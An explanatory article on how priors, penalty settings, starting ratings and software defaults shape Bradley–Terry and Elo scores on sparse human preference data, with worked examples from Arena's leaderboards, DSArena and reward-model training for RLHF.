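# How priors and defaults in sparse human preference data distort model evaluation and reward learning

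## How human comparisons become scores

Human preference data record which of two answers a person liked better. To evaluate language models, an organisation collects these judgments on a public website and uses them to rank competing models. To train a language model, a developer fits a separate model, called a reward model, to the judgments and then adjusts the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. This training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with the success of ChatGPT.

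Model evaluation and reward learning both turn judgments such as "answer A is better than answer B" into numbers, often with very few judgments to work from. A model new to a leaderboard has hardly any votes, and a particular pair of answers has often been judged only once. The calculation fills these gaps with assumptions about where scores start, how far a few votes may move them and how much a tie counts. The analyst chose some of these assumptions, and others are software defaults. They enter at different steps between the vote and the published score, and they can change which model or behaviour people appear to prefer.

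### From a vote to an equation

The best-known public collection of comparisons comes from Arena, a site that the research organisation LMSYS opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and that a separate company now runs. A visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two models, which the site picks and labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor may continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad), and sees the models' names only afterwards (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Each such judgment is called a pairwise comparison. According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site asks for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because it is hard to hold so many visitors to one grading standard.

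According to Arena's *FAQ*, these votes become rankings through the Bradley–Terry model. The idea is older than computing. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Each competitor *i* has one positive number, its strength γ, and the strengths determine the chance of winning:

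$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

A competitor of strength 3 therefore beats a competitor of strength 1 in three meetings out of four. Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the strength, u = ln γ, because it can take any value, positive or negative. The same equation then reads

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(u_i - u_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stands at 50% when the two scores are equal and approaches 0% or 100% as they move apart.

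The equation uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, so the analyst has to choose where zero lies, no matter how many votes there are. Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to zero. Another common convention, which Fang and colleagues list, is to make all the scores sum to zero.

Reward models use the same equation that leaderboards use to give each language model a single score, but they score individual answers instead. The score r(x, y) of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the output of a neural network, usually a language model with a small extra layer that produces one number. The chance that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

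A leaderboard fits a separate score for each model, so the fitted scores provide no information about a model that nobody has judged. A reward model computes all its scores with one network, which will score any answer to any prompt, including answers that no person has compared. Its zero point is also less constrained than a leaderboard's. Because the two answers in a comparison share a prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change any predicted choice.

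### Finding the scores

The standard way to fit the equation is maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Suppose a new model has met one opponent four times, winning the first three comparisons and losing the fourth. If the two were equally strong, the probability of these results would be 0.5⁴, or 0.063. If the new model won 90% of the time, it would be 0.9³ × 0.1, or 0.073. The probability peaks at 0.105, when the win rate is 75%, so the maximum likelihood estimate makes the new model three times as strong as its opponent.

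With many models the analyst multiplies the probabilities of all the votes and looks for the set of scores that makes the product largest:

$$L(u) = \prod_{\text{votes}} \sigma(u_{\text{winner}} - u_{\text{loser}})$$

A product of a million fractions is too small for a computer to store accurately. Clayton, in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, shows step by step how to avoid this by taking the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum without changing which scores are best. The result has the form of logistic regression, a common method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each vote becomes a row of numbers with +1 for one model in the comparison, −1 for the other and 0 for all the rest, and the regression's coefficients are the scores.

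Training a reward model works the same way. Lambert gives the penalty, or loss, for one comparison as −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), and minimising the sum of these losses is the same as maximising the likelihood. Fitting a leaderboard adjusts a few hundred scores, while training a reward model adjusts all the weights of a network.

Until December 2023, Arena instead used Elo ratings, the chess system, which updates two players' scores after every game and so gives recent games more weight. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post announcing the switch, LMSYS argued that the order of the games need not matter because most language models stay the same from month to month and it had the full record of votes. Fits to identical votes can still produce slightly different scores. In *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, a user, eduagarcia, pointed out small differences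 between the scores on Arena's public leaderboard and those in its published notebook. The reply attributed them to numerical error in solving the regression, as both used the same data and settings.

### What a point is worth

Leaderboards rarely print the raw coefficients. They stretch them onto a scale that looks like chess ratings, with values in the region of 1,000 to 1,500. On the chess scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so the predicted win rate for a lead of *d* points is

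$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

To convert the natural-logarithm scores above to Elo ratings, one multiplies them by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant. Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* starts from the same ten-to-one rule to rate climbers and climbing routes.

Published descriptions sometimes omit the factor of ln 10. In a technical note on extending the model, Arena writes that it normally multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, which it calls a "purely cosmetic transformation". Applied to coefficients from an ordinary logistic regression, this would make 400 points worth odds of only *e* to one, about 2.7 to one. But the code includes the factor, at least for the older leaderboard. In a copy of Arena's FastChat program that Hugging Face hosts, each row of the regression contains +ln 10 and −ln 10 in place of +1 and −1. This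 makes the coefficients smaller by a factor of ln 10, so multiplying them by 400 gives the true chess scale.

Other projects have borrowed the method without the factor. In the code of BigCodeArena, an arena for programming tasks, the Bradley–Terry function declares a base of 10 but never uses it, and its rows contain plain +1 and −1. If the Bradley–Terry fit fails, the program falls back on a sequential Elo function that does use base 10, so the meaning of a point depends on which function ran.

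| Lead in points | Win rate, base ten (FastChat) | Win rate, base *e* (BigCodeArena) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 50.6% |
| 35 | 55.0% | 52.2% |
| 100 | 64.0% | 56.2% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 73.1% |

The choice of base doesn't change the order of the models, but anyone converting a score gap into a win rate needs to know it. A model that wins three of every four comparisons leads by 191 points on one scale and by 439 on the other.

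The constant is as arbitrary as the zero point it replaces. FastChat shifts all scores so that LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, gets exactly 800. A score of 1,500 therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other models on the same list.

Score gaps at the top of the leaderboard are now small. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of the second model and 34 ahead of the fifteenth (Arena, 2026). At base ten, 7 points correspond to a win rate of 51.0%, and 34 points to 54.9%. Voters would therefore split almost evenly between the first and fifteenth models, and an assumption that moves a score by ten or twenty points can move a model past several competitors.

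### Where the data are sparse

In January 2024, when Chiang and colleagues described the site, Arena had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users on 50 models. Whether that is enough depends on what one divides the votes by.

Models averaged about 8,000 votes each, but the counts varied widely. In a selection of 16 models that LMSYS had published the month before, they ranged from 1,041 for PPLX-7B-Online to 15,974 for a version of GPT-3.5. Arena also deliberately directs votes to pairs of models that perform similarly, because those are the hardest to tell apart.

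Per pair of models, the data have thinned as the site has grown. The number of possible pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of models, and votes have not kept up:

| Arena, text | January 2024 | November 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 243,329 | 9,241,799 | 38 times |
| Models | 50 | 427 | 8.5 times |
| Possible pairs | 1,225 | 90,951 | 74 times |
| Votes per possible pair | 199 | 102 | about half |

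The average of 102 makes the data look less sparse than it is, because it combines pairs that met often with pairs that never met. When Clayton worked on the data, Arena had about 1.7 million votes on 138 models. A result is defined by which model appeared as A, which appeared as B, and whether the vote was a win, a loss or a tie. That gives 56,718 possible results, of which only about 22,000 had occurred.

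The Bradley–Terry model fills such gaps by inference. If the odds are two to one that A beats B, and two to one that B beats C, the equation gives odds of four to one that A beats C, even if nobody has compared the two. This works only if a chain of comparisons links every model to every other; without one, as Fang and colleagues note, there is no overall ranking to find. For 427 models, the equation replaces 90,951 win rates with 426 free numbers. It also rules out cycles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, so the published comparison of any pair without votes rests on the assumption that no such cycles exist.

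In 2023, LMSYS rated an older version of GPT-4 49 points above a newer one, which predicts that the older version would win 57% of the time. Visitors had not compared the two directly because OpenAI's update had replaced the older version with the newer one. The older version had also not been compared with models added later. LMSYS listed these missing comparisons as one possible explanation for the gap, along with a change in the site's visitors and a real preference for the older version. It then put the older version back online to collect direct comparisons. After 1,000 new votes, the older version was still doing well.

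Votes are even sparser when divided by prompt or by answer. Visitors write their own prompts and the models generate new answers each time, so a given pair of answers normally receives only one vote. Analysts can pool prompts into categories, but some categories contain only a small share of the data. In January 2024, 77% of Arena's conversations were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and every other language had less than 2%. The November 2026 leaderboard for prompts about software and IT services draws on 3,086,586 votes (Arena, 2026), an average of 34 per possible pair of models, and one point separates its top two models.

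Arena's January 2024 figures average 2.7 votes per person, too few to tell one voter's taste from another's. Training data can instead come from a few people who each contribute a lot. Anthropic's HH dataset, which is widely used for reward models, has 338,704 conversations from 143 people, or about 2,400 each.

Arena's *FAQ* says that more votes make the leaderboard more reliable. This is true for a fixed set of models, but Arena keeps adding new ones. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records new entries on every day from 13 to 16 October 2026, including eight on the search leaderboard in one day. Nine million votes on older models make the scores of a new model's opponents more precise, which helps, but the new model starts with no votes of its own. Each new vote also tends to come with a new prompt and two new answers, so the number of votes per answer pair stays at one however large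 the total grows.

### What fills the gap

An analyst can score a new model from only four comparisons. If the model wins three of them against an opponent rated at 1,000 points, maximum likelihood places it at 1,191, because odds of three to one correspond to a 191-point lead on the Elo scale.

An analyst who doubts that four votes can support such a lead may add a prior, an assumption about the scores made before counting the votes. She can express it as pseudo-votes, which are imaginary results counted alongside the real ones. If she gives the new model one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against the same opponent, its record becomes four wins and two losses, the odds drop to two to one, and its score drops to 1,120. This pull towards a central value is called shrinkage, and it weakens as real votes accumulate. With 300 wins in 400 comparisons, the new model would score 1,191 without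 the pseudo-votes and 1,190 with them.

The prior largely determines a model's score during the cold start, the period in which the model has few votes or none. With no votes, the pseudo-votes put it at 1,000. A first vote in its favour lifts it to 1,120, the same score it would have after three wins and one loss. Without the prior, maximum likelihood would give a model with one win and no losses no finite score. A more confident analyst might have used half a pseudo-vote on each side, and a more cautious one might have used ten, but four real votes are too few to show which choice is right.

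A default is the value or rule that a system applies where there are no data or nobody has made a choice. When the BigCodeArena program has fewer than two comparisons to work with, it gives every model 1,000 points and a margin of error of zero, which its results table prints as a dash. The FastChat function that computes Arena's older scores has "mle", for maximum likelihood estimate, in its name, but it also applies a default penalty on large coefficients, because it calls the regression routine of the scikit-learn software library without choosing a penalty setting. This penalty is a form of prior, since it draws every score towards a common centre. BigCodeArena's code switches it off. In its note on the extended model, Arena deliberately includes a penalty to prevent overfitting and to guarantee a unique answer when the sample is small. The penalty in FastChat hardly moves a score when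 each model has thousands of votes, but with only a handful it can move one by more than the gap between first place and fifteenth.

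## Why a prior is needed, and how its strength can reverse a ranking

### Scores that run to infinity

Without a penalty, a model that has won every vote has no finite score. If model A has met one opponent three times and won each time, a 191-point lead would give those three wins a probability of 0.75³, or 0.42. (Scores in this section are relative to that opponent, whose score is zero.) The probability of three wins rises to 0.75 at 400 points, 0.97 at 800, and 0.997 at 1,200. Each increase in A's score makes the votes more probable, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. For the same reason, the estimate for a model that has lost every vote is minus infinity, and the same problem arises in a reward model for any pair of answers that has a single vote.

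Newman (2022), in *Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons*, points out that two unbeaten competitors both get infinite scores, so the scores can't rank one above the other. This is true even if one won 3 votes and the other won 300.

The scores of a group of models can also grow without bound, even if each model has sometimes lost. Suppose models P and Q have each beaten the other once, and so have R and S, but P and Q have won every vote against R and S. All four have both wins and losses, yet the likelihood keeps rising as the scores of the two pairs move apart. Fang and colleagues give the general condition, which Ford proved in 1957. A unique and finite set of scores exists if and only if, however one divides the models into two groups, each group contains a model that has beaten a model in the other. Equivalently, if one draws an arrow from every winner to every loser, there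 must be a path along the arrows from any model to any other. This is stricter than requiring a chain of comparisons between all the models, because the direction of the wins matters.

A large leaderboard with well-connected comparisons almost always meets Ford's condition, but adding a new model often breaks it for the first few hours, because the model may have won or lost every vote so far. Even a model exactly as strong as its opponents will win all or lose all of its first three votes a quarter of the time, and a model that beats them 75% of the time will do so in 44% of cases. Categories with few votes have the same problem.

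Software can hide the fact that an unbeaten model has no finite maximum likelihood score. Scorio, a Python library that turns right and wrong answers to test questions into pairwise wins, offers a maximum likelihood fit that keeps the logarithm of each strength within 30 of the average, or about 5,200 points. An unbeaten model therefore gets a finite score, but the number depends on this limit, or on when the program stopped searching, rather than on the votes.

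Leaving out the prior also makes an assumption. Newman notes that maximum likelihood amounts to assuming in advance that every score from minus infinity to plus infinity is equally likely. Almost all of that range consists of huge positive or negative scores, so an analyst who took the assumption literally would expect nearly every contest to have an almost certain winner.

### A prior as extra votes

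Newman starts instead from the chance *p* that a competitor beats an average opponent, and assumes that all values of *p* between 0 and 1 are equally likely. If the average opponent has a score of zero, then p = σ(u), where *u* is the competitor's score in natural-logarithm units. To restate the assumption in terms of *u*, one takes the rate at which *p* changes with *u*:

$$f(u) = \frac{dp}{du} = \sigma(u)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(u)\bigr) = \frac{1}{(1+e^{-u})(1+e^{u})}$$

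This bell-shaped curve is the logistic distribution. The same formula gives the probability of one win followed by one loss against an opponent with a score of zero, so multiplying the likelihood by this prior is equivalent to adding one pseudo-win and one pseudo-loss against an average opponent to every model's record. The scores that maximize this product are called maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimates. They are always finite because every model has now both beaten and lost to the same imaginary opponent, which satisfies Ford's condition whatever the real votes are.

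Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, describes the general version, with *k* pseudo-wins and *k* pseudo-losses. The number *k* sets the strength of the prior and need not be whole. With k = 0 the method reduces to maximum likelihood, and k = 1 is Newman's prior. A 1993 rating system for American college hockey used k = ½. For a model with *w* wins and *l* losses against a single opponent at the centre of the prior, the score is simply

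$$\text{score} = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{w+k}{l+k}$$

### How the order reverses

Now add a model B, which has won 70 of 100 votes against the opponent that A has beaten three times out of three. The formula gives the following scores:

| Pseudo-wins and pseudo-losses, *k* | A (3 of 3) | B (70 of 100) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 147 | A |
| 0.5 | 338 | 146 | A |
| 1 | 241 | 144 | A |
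| 2 | 159 | 141 | A |
| 3 | 120 | 138 | B |
| 5 | 82 | 132 | B |
| 10 | 46 | 120 | B |

The votes are the same in every row, but raising k from 0.5 to 10 lowers A's score by 292 points and B's by 25. The two models tie when (3 + k)/k equals (70 + k)/(30 + k), at k = 90/37, or about 2.4.

Both k = 1 and k = 10 are plausible choices. With k = 1, the analyst treats a 95% win rate against an average opponent as just as likely as a 55% win rate. With k = 10, she expects about two-thirds of models to win between 39% and 61% of the time. That expectation suits a field of close rivals, such as the top of Arena's text leaderboard, where the first model would beat the fifteenth in only 55% of votes. It would poorly suit a list that includes both the latest systems and small models from several years ago. The right value depends on how widely the models differ, and A's three votes contain very little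 information about that.

The ranking can change even when the prior stays the same because, as Newman warns, a MAP estimate depends on the scale on which the software looks for the maximum. Searching over the scores *u* with the k = 1 prior gives the figures in the table, with A at 241 and B at 144. Searching over the strengths γ = e^u with the same prior and votes gives γ = w/(l + 2), which puts B ahead with 136 to A's 70. Newman searches over *u* because he considers the scores more fundamental, but this is a convention, and a leaderboard's readers could not detect it from the published ranks.

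### Other shapes of prior

Many programs use a Gaussian prior, under which the scores *u* follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance *v*. The negative logarithm of that distribution is u²/2v plus a constant, so finding the MAP estimate means minimising

$$\sum_{\text{votes}} -\log \sigma(u_{\text{winner}} - u_{\text{loser}}) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i u_i^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{v}$$

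The second term is a squared penalty, and a narrower prior means a larger λ. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* that this problem always has one finite solution, and that winning a comparison never lowers a model's score. They also show that one extra comparison can move the scores only by a limited amount. This limit matters on public websites, where people often click the wrong button.

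Near the centre, a Gaussian prior with λ = k/2 has almost the same effect as *k* pseudo-wins and *k* pseudo-losses. Model A scores 225 with λ = 0.5 and 241 with k = 1, and B scores 144 under both. The two priors differ more for stronger models, because the pull of the pseudo-votes levels off as the score rises, while the pull of the Gaussian prior's squared penalty keeps growing in proportion to it. A model with 990 wins in 1,000 has a maximum likelihood score of 798, which falls to 782 with one pseudo-win and one pseudo-loss and to 763 with the Gaussian prior at λ = 0.5. An analyst who expects an occasional outstanding model therefore has reason to prefer the pseudo-votes, which act as a logistic prior.

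A gamma prior applies to the strengths γ rather than to their logarithms. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, use one in a method that also estimates how reliable each rater is. They chose it because it keeps the calculation fast and stable. If every rater is fully reliable and never guesses at random, the program repeats this update until the strengths settle:

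$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i + a - 1}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j) + b}$$

Here *w* is the model's total number of wins, *n* is its number of votes against each opponent, and *a* and *b* are the settings of the prior. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, this is Zermelo's original procedure for maximum likelihood. A larger *a* adds pseudo-wins to the numerator without matching pseudo-losses, so the prior is not symmetric between wins and losses. Setting *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 gives a prior that peaks at the opponent's strength. Under this prior, A scores 120 with its three wins and B leads with 137, while a model with three losses would score −208. Under the logistic prior with *k* = 1, three wins give 241 and three losses give −241.

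Under a Dirichlet prior, the strengths are shares of a fixed total. If strengths are drawn independently from one gamma distribution and divided by their sum, they follow a Dirichlet distribution, so the gamma and Dirichlet priors imply the same beliefs about who beats whom.

Whelan compared several families of priors against four requirements for a rating system meant to use only game results. The prior should not change if any two teams swap places, or if wins and losses swap places. It should be a proper probability distribution, with a total probability of one. Removing a team should not change the prior for the remaining teams.

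| Prior | Same for every team | Same for wins and losses | Proper distribution | Unaffected by removing a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (maximum likelihood) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum entropy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jeffreys | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dirichlet, equal settings | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gaussian, equal settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logistic, equal settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

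Whelan did not assess the gamma prior, but it must fail in the same way as the Dirichlet prior because the two imply the same beliefs about the results.

The fourth requirement matters on a leaderboard that adds models every week. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians derive from how much information the planned comparisons would provide, does not meet it. Whelan considers two teams that play each other twice. If they are the only teams, this prior gives them a 25% chance of winning one game each. Adding a third team lowers that chance to 21.6%, even though neither of them has played it. With such a prior, adding an unrelated model with no votes to a leaderboard could change the gap between two older ones.

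The Gaussian and logistic priors meet all four requirements of Whelan's test, so either shape is reasonable. The test does not determine the value of *k* or λ, and changing that value reversed the order of A and B.

### Where the centre lies

Fageot and colleagues show that the fitted scores always average zero under a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The prior therefore pulls every score towards the average of all competitors.

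A prior centred on the pool average understates the scores of strong newcomers. Suppose a new model splits 20 votes evenly with an opponent whose well-established score is 300 points above the average. Maximum likelihood gives the newcomer 300 points as well. Adding one pseudo-win and one pseudo-loss against an average opponent reduces its score to 277, which puts it 23 points behind a model that it matched. The same prior overstates weak newcomers. One that splits 20 votes evenly with an opponent 300 points below the average gets −277, which is 23 points too high. The effect also depends on which old models remain in the pool. If a leaderboard keeps hundreds of outdated models, its average lies well below the current leaders, and the prior pulls every strong new model down towards that average.

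An analyst could instead centre the prior on the average score of the developer's earlier models, or of the model's family. Suppose two new models have each won three of four votes against an opponent at zero. The first developer's earlier models average 150 points, and the second's average −50. With one pseudo-win and one pseudo-loss against an opponent at the developer's average, the first model scores 175 and the second 104. The models have identical records, but the 71-point gap between them is twice the distance from first to fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. The gap shrinks as votes arrive, and is about one point once each model has 300 wins in 400 votes.

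Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose of the score. If a developer's earlier models help to predict the quality of its next one, a prior centred on their average will predict better than one centred on the pool, and a company choosing a model to buy might want the best prediction. But a public arena hides the models' names from voters so that reputation can't influence the result, and a developer-specific prior would let reputation affect the scores after voting. Whelan rules out such information as "unfair" in a rating system. His position is stronger for a leaderboard that presents its scores as the voters' preferences. The choice of centre matters most for a model with no votes, because its starting rating is the centre itself.

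### Estimating the strength from the data

Empirical Bayes uses the votes to set *k*, the strength of the prior. For each candidate *k*, the analyst calculates the probability of the observed votes, averaged over all the strengths that the prior allows for the items being ranked, then picks the *k* that makes this probability highest.

For A's record of three wins in three, under the logistic prior, the averaged probability works out as

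$$P(\text{three wins}) = \frac{k+2}{4(2k+1)}$$

This is 0.25 at *k* = 1 and rises towards 0.5 as *k* approaches zero. Empirical Bayes applied to A's votes alone therefore gives no prior, and A's score is infinite again. With B's 100 votes included, the best value of *k* is about 1.5, which puts A ahead by 191 points to 142. But the votes are only weak evidence for this value over others. At *k* = 2.4, where the models are level, the votes are 96% as probable as they are at the best value, and at *k* = 10, where B leads by 75 points, they are still half as probable.

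The method needs many models because the strength of the prior depends on how widely they differ. When each model has plenty of votes, the analyst can estimate the real variance between models more simply, by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the published scores, which includes both.

The package page for LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software that calculates Arena's leaderboards (LMArena is Arena's former name), includes an example with ten models, and gives the sampling variance of each score. The ten scores have a variance of 338, and the sampling variances average 24. The difference of 314 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18 points. Empirical Bayes would then give a new model's own votes a weight of

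$$\frac{\text{real variance}}{\text{real variance} + \text{sampling variance}}$$

and the pool average the rest. A new model with 20 votes against equal opponents has a standard error of about 78 points, or a sampling variance of about 6,000, so its own votes would get a weight of only 5%.

That answer is misleading because the example shows only the ten highest-scoring models, whose scores are close together. If the standard deviation across a wider pool were 100 points, the newcomer's votes would get a weight of 62%. Someone has to decide which models to group the newcomer with before the data can determine the strength of the prior.

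The pool may also be too small to estimate the variance well. With 12 models, the estimate would have a standard error of about 43% even if every score were exact. When there are so few votes that the noise exceeds the visible spread, the subtraction gives zero or a negative number, and the method assigns every model the same score. And a new model isn't a random draw from the pool, since developers usually release models they expect to beat their previous ones.

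Standard empirical Bayes then treats the estimated strength as exact, which makes the final scores look more certain than they are. Whelan points to a hierarchical method he developed with Gabriel Phelan for baseball, in which the strength of the prior has its own probability distribution. The scores then reflect the uncertainty about the strength, but the analyst still has to choose that distribution, and with few competitors the choice will influence the result.

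### Settings in current software

Arena does not publish one clear figure for its prior. Its 2024 note on extending the Bradley–Terry model adds a penalty to the summed loss but gives no value for the penalty's weight, λ. The penalty is λ times either the sum of the scores' absolute values or the square root of the sum of their squares. Both differ from the squared penalty of a Gaussian prior, and the absolute-value penalty can hold a score at exactly zero. With λ = 1.5, for example, A would stay at zero despite its three wins.

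Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a page last updated in April 2026, directs readers who want to audit the rankings to the Arena-Rank code. LMArena's announcement of *Arena-Rank* mentions a feature that reweights votes so that models with fewer votes are treated fairly, but it doesn't mention a penalty. Its example sets only the number of competitors, so a user who copies it accepts whatever default the code contains. Reweighting can't replace a prior, because doubling or halving the weight of each of A's wins still leaves A unbeaten, with an infinite maximum likelihood score.

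Other projects state their settings. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena where people compare complete data analyses by AI agents. It uses the squared penalty on the summed loss with λ = 0.5, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 246 points, or roughly one pseudo-win and one pseudo-loss per model. Scorio's version with a prior defaults to a variance of 1, or λ = 1, which makes the prior twice as strong, with a standard deviation of 174 points. If the opponent sits at the centre, both defaults keep A ahead of B, though Scorio's does so narrowly, by 153 points to 141. A Gaussian prior reverses their order once λ exceeds about 1.15.

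On DSArena's full data of 2,038 votes and 12 models, the penalty has little effect. Claude Opus 5 won 324 of its 366 votes and leads with 1,858 points on a scale centred on 1,500. The penalty lowers its score by roughly five points, while its lead over the second model is 133. But Sun and colleagues use the same λ for much smaller subsets, such as the roughly 194 votes in which people gave "Faster" as a reason for their choice. Each model appears in about 32 of these votes on average, compared with 340 in the full data, so the penalty has about ten times as much weight relative to the votes and pulls the "Faster" ratings closer to 1,500. Part of the difference between a model's "Faster" rating and its overall rating may therefore come from the penalty rather than from what users thought of its speed.

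Keeping λ fixed on a summed loss at least keeps the prior itself the same, so its influence declines as votes accumulate. Some programs minimise the average loss per vote instead, and then the same setting has a different meaning. For *n* votes in total,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{votes}} \text{loss} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i u_i^2 \quad\text{has the same solution as}\quad \sum_{\text{votes}} \text{loss} + \frac{n\lambda}{2}\sum_i u_i^2$$

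A fixed penalty on the average loss thus becomes a stronger prior as the total number of votes grows. Suppose a leaderboard sets this penalty at λ = 0.0005, and A again has three wins in three votes against an opponent at the centre. A scores 153 if the leaderboard has 2,000 votes in total, 24 if it has 20,000, and 3 if it has 200,000, even though all the additional votes compare other models.

Copying a penalty from one program to another is therefore risky. The *Bradley-Terry Model* page in the documentation of the software package winference gives a default penalty of 0.0001. If this were the λ of a squared penalty on the summed loss, there would be almost no prior, and A's three wins would give it about 1,425 points. If the loss were averaged over 10,000 votes, the same λ would be as strong as Scorio's default, and A would score 153.

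## How a new model gets its first score

Online rating systems avoid infinite scores without an explicit penalty by giving every new model the same starting rating and limiting how far each vote can move it. Arena ranked its models this way for most of 2023. The starting rating can affect a model's score for hundreds of votes.

### Elo's starting rating and step size

In the Elo system, the ratings of two models predict the result of a vote between them. If the first model has rating *R* and an expected result *E*, its rating after the vote is

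$$R' = R + K\,(S - E)$$

where *S* is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. The step size *K* limits how far one vote can move a rating. The Arena code reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) starts every model at 1,000 and uses K = 4. Chess usually has larger steps, with 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

Suppose a new model starts at 1,000, its true rating is 1,200, and all its opponents stay at 1,000. It will win 76% of its votes, but the formula initially predicts 50%. The average vote therefore adds 0.26 × K points at first, which is about one point at K = 4 and eight at K = 32. The gains shrink as the rating rises. The model closes half the gap, reaching 1,100, after about 140 votes at K = 4 and about 17 at K = 32. A batch fit to the same 140 votes, with one pseudo-win and one pseudo-loss at 1,000, would put it at 1,197, so starting at 1,000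 with K = 4 is a much stronger prior than those two pseudo-votes.

A larger step makes the rating noisier, because the latest votes always move it. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) gives the variance of a settled rating as about 87K on the chess scale, where K is the step size. The typical error is therefore 19 points at K = 4 and 53 at K = 32. By Szczecinski's rule of thumb, the higher-rated of two models is better with 84% confidence when their ratings differ by √(174K) points, which is 26 points at K = 4 and 75 at K = 32. A 75-point difference is more than twice the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard.

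*Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) also finds that the error grows with the square root of *K* when *K* is small. More votes do not remove all of this error. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) shows that even the long-run average of an Elo rating can differ from a player's true strength.

The order of the votes matters too. The table follows a model that starts at 1,000 and meets only opponents fixed at 1,000:

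| | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after one win | 1,002 | 1,016 |
| Votes to reach 1,100, if the true rating is 1,200 | about 140 | about 17 |
| Typical error after many votes | 19 points | 53 points |
| Rating after 15 wins, then 5 losses | 1,018 | 1,070 |
| Rating after 5 losses, then 15 wins | 1,020 | 1,141 |

The last two rows contain the same 20 results. Maximum likelihood gives 1,191 for either order.

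### Why Arena replaced Elo

When Chiang and colleagues launched the site in April 2023, they wanted a system that could place a new model after relatively few trials. Their first table ranked nine models on 4,700 votes. They initially paired models they expected to be close, then switched to uniform pairing. They added FastChat-T5 near the end of the week. A model added late has fewer votes to move it away from its starting rating.

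By December, Chiang and colleagues had tried to find a value of *K* that kept ratings stable while letting new models climb quickly. The ratings still varied considerably, so they shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders and computed Elo scores for each.

*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this remedy. The researchers simulated 1,000 votes between two models, started both at 1,400, and tried step sizes (*K*) from 1 to 64. When the stronger model won only slightly more than half the votes, a single ordering of the votes could rank the weaker one higher, especially with a large *K*. Averaging over at least 100 orderings made the ranking much more stable. They found the same pattern in human votes on 400 prompts, where one Dolly model beat another by 51% to 49%.

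But averaging over orderings doesn't remove the influence of the starting rating. In another simulation by Boubdir and colleagues, model A beat B 51% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and A never met C. With *K* = 1, the average over 100 orderings put B 20 points ahead of A. B had gained points directly from C, while A could gain them only through B, and neither rating had finished moving away from its starting value of 1,400. With *K* = 16, A led by 7 points, the gap that a 51% win rate implies. Boubdir and colleagues recommend a small *K* for closely matched models and a larger one for clear winners, but nobody knows yet which case applies to a new model.

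A batch Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so it needs no starting rating, step size or vote order. Chiang and colleagues found that, for models with many votes, switching from Elo left the average ratings very similar and the rankings almost the same. The confidence intervals improved more. The old ones measured variation between individual Elo runs and were too wide, while the new ones were wider for recent models with few votes.

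In its note on extending the model, Arena describes the online score's failure to converge as a drawback but also a benefit, because the score can follow a change in the votes. A batch fit assumes that each model stays the same. It also lacks the starting rating that kept an unbeaten newcomer's online score finite.

### Ratings that store their own uncertainty

Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman designed for chess, keeps a starting rating but gives each competitor its own step size. It stores a second number, the rating deviation σ, which measures how uncertain the rating is. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, describe the update. Against an opponent whose rating is known exactly, the step size is

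$$K_{\text{Glicko}} = \frac{q}{1/\sigma^2 + q^2E(1-E)}, \qquad q = \frac{\ln 10}{400}$$

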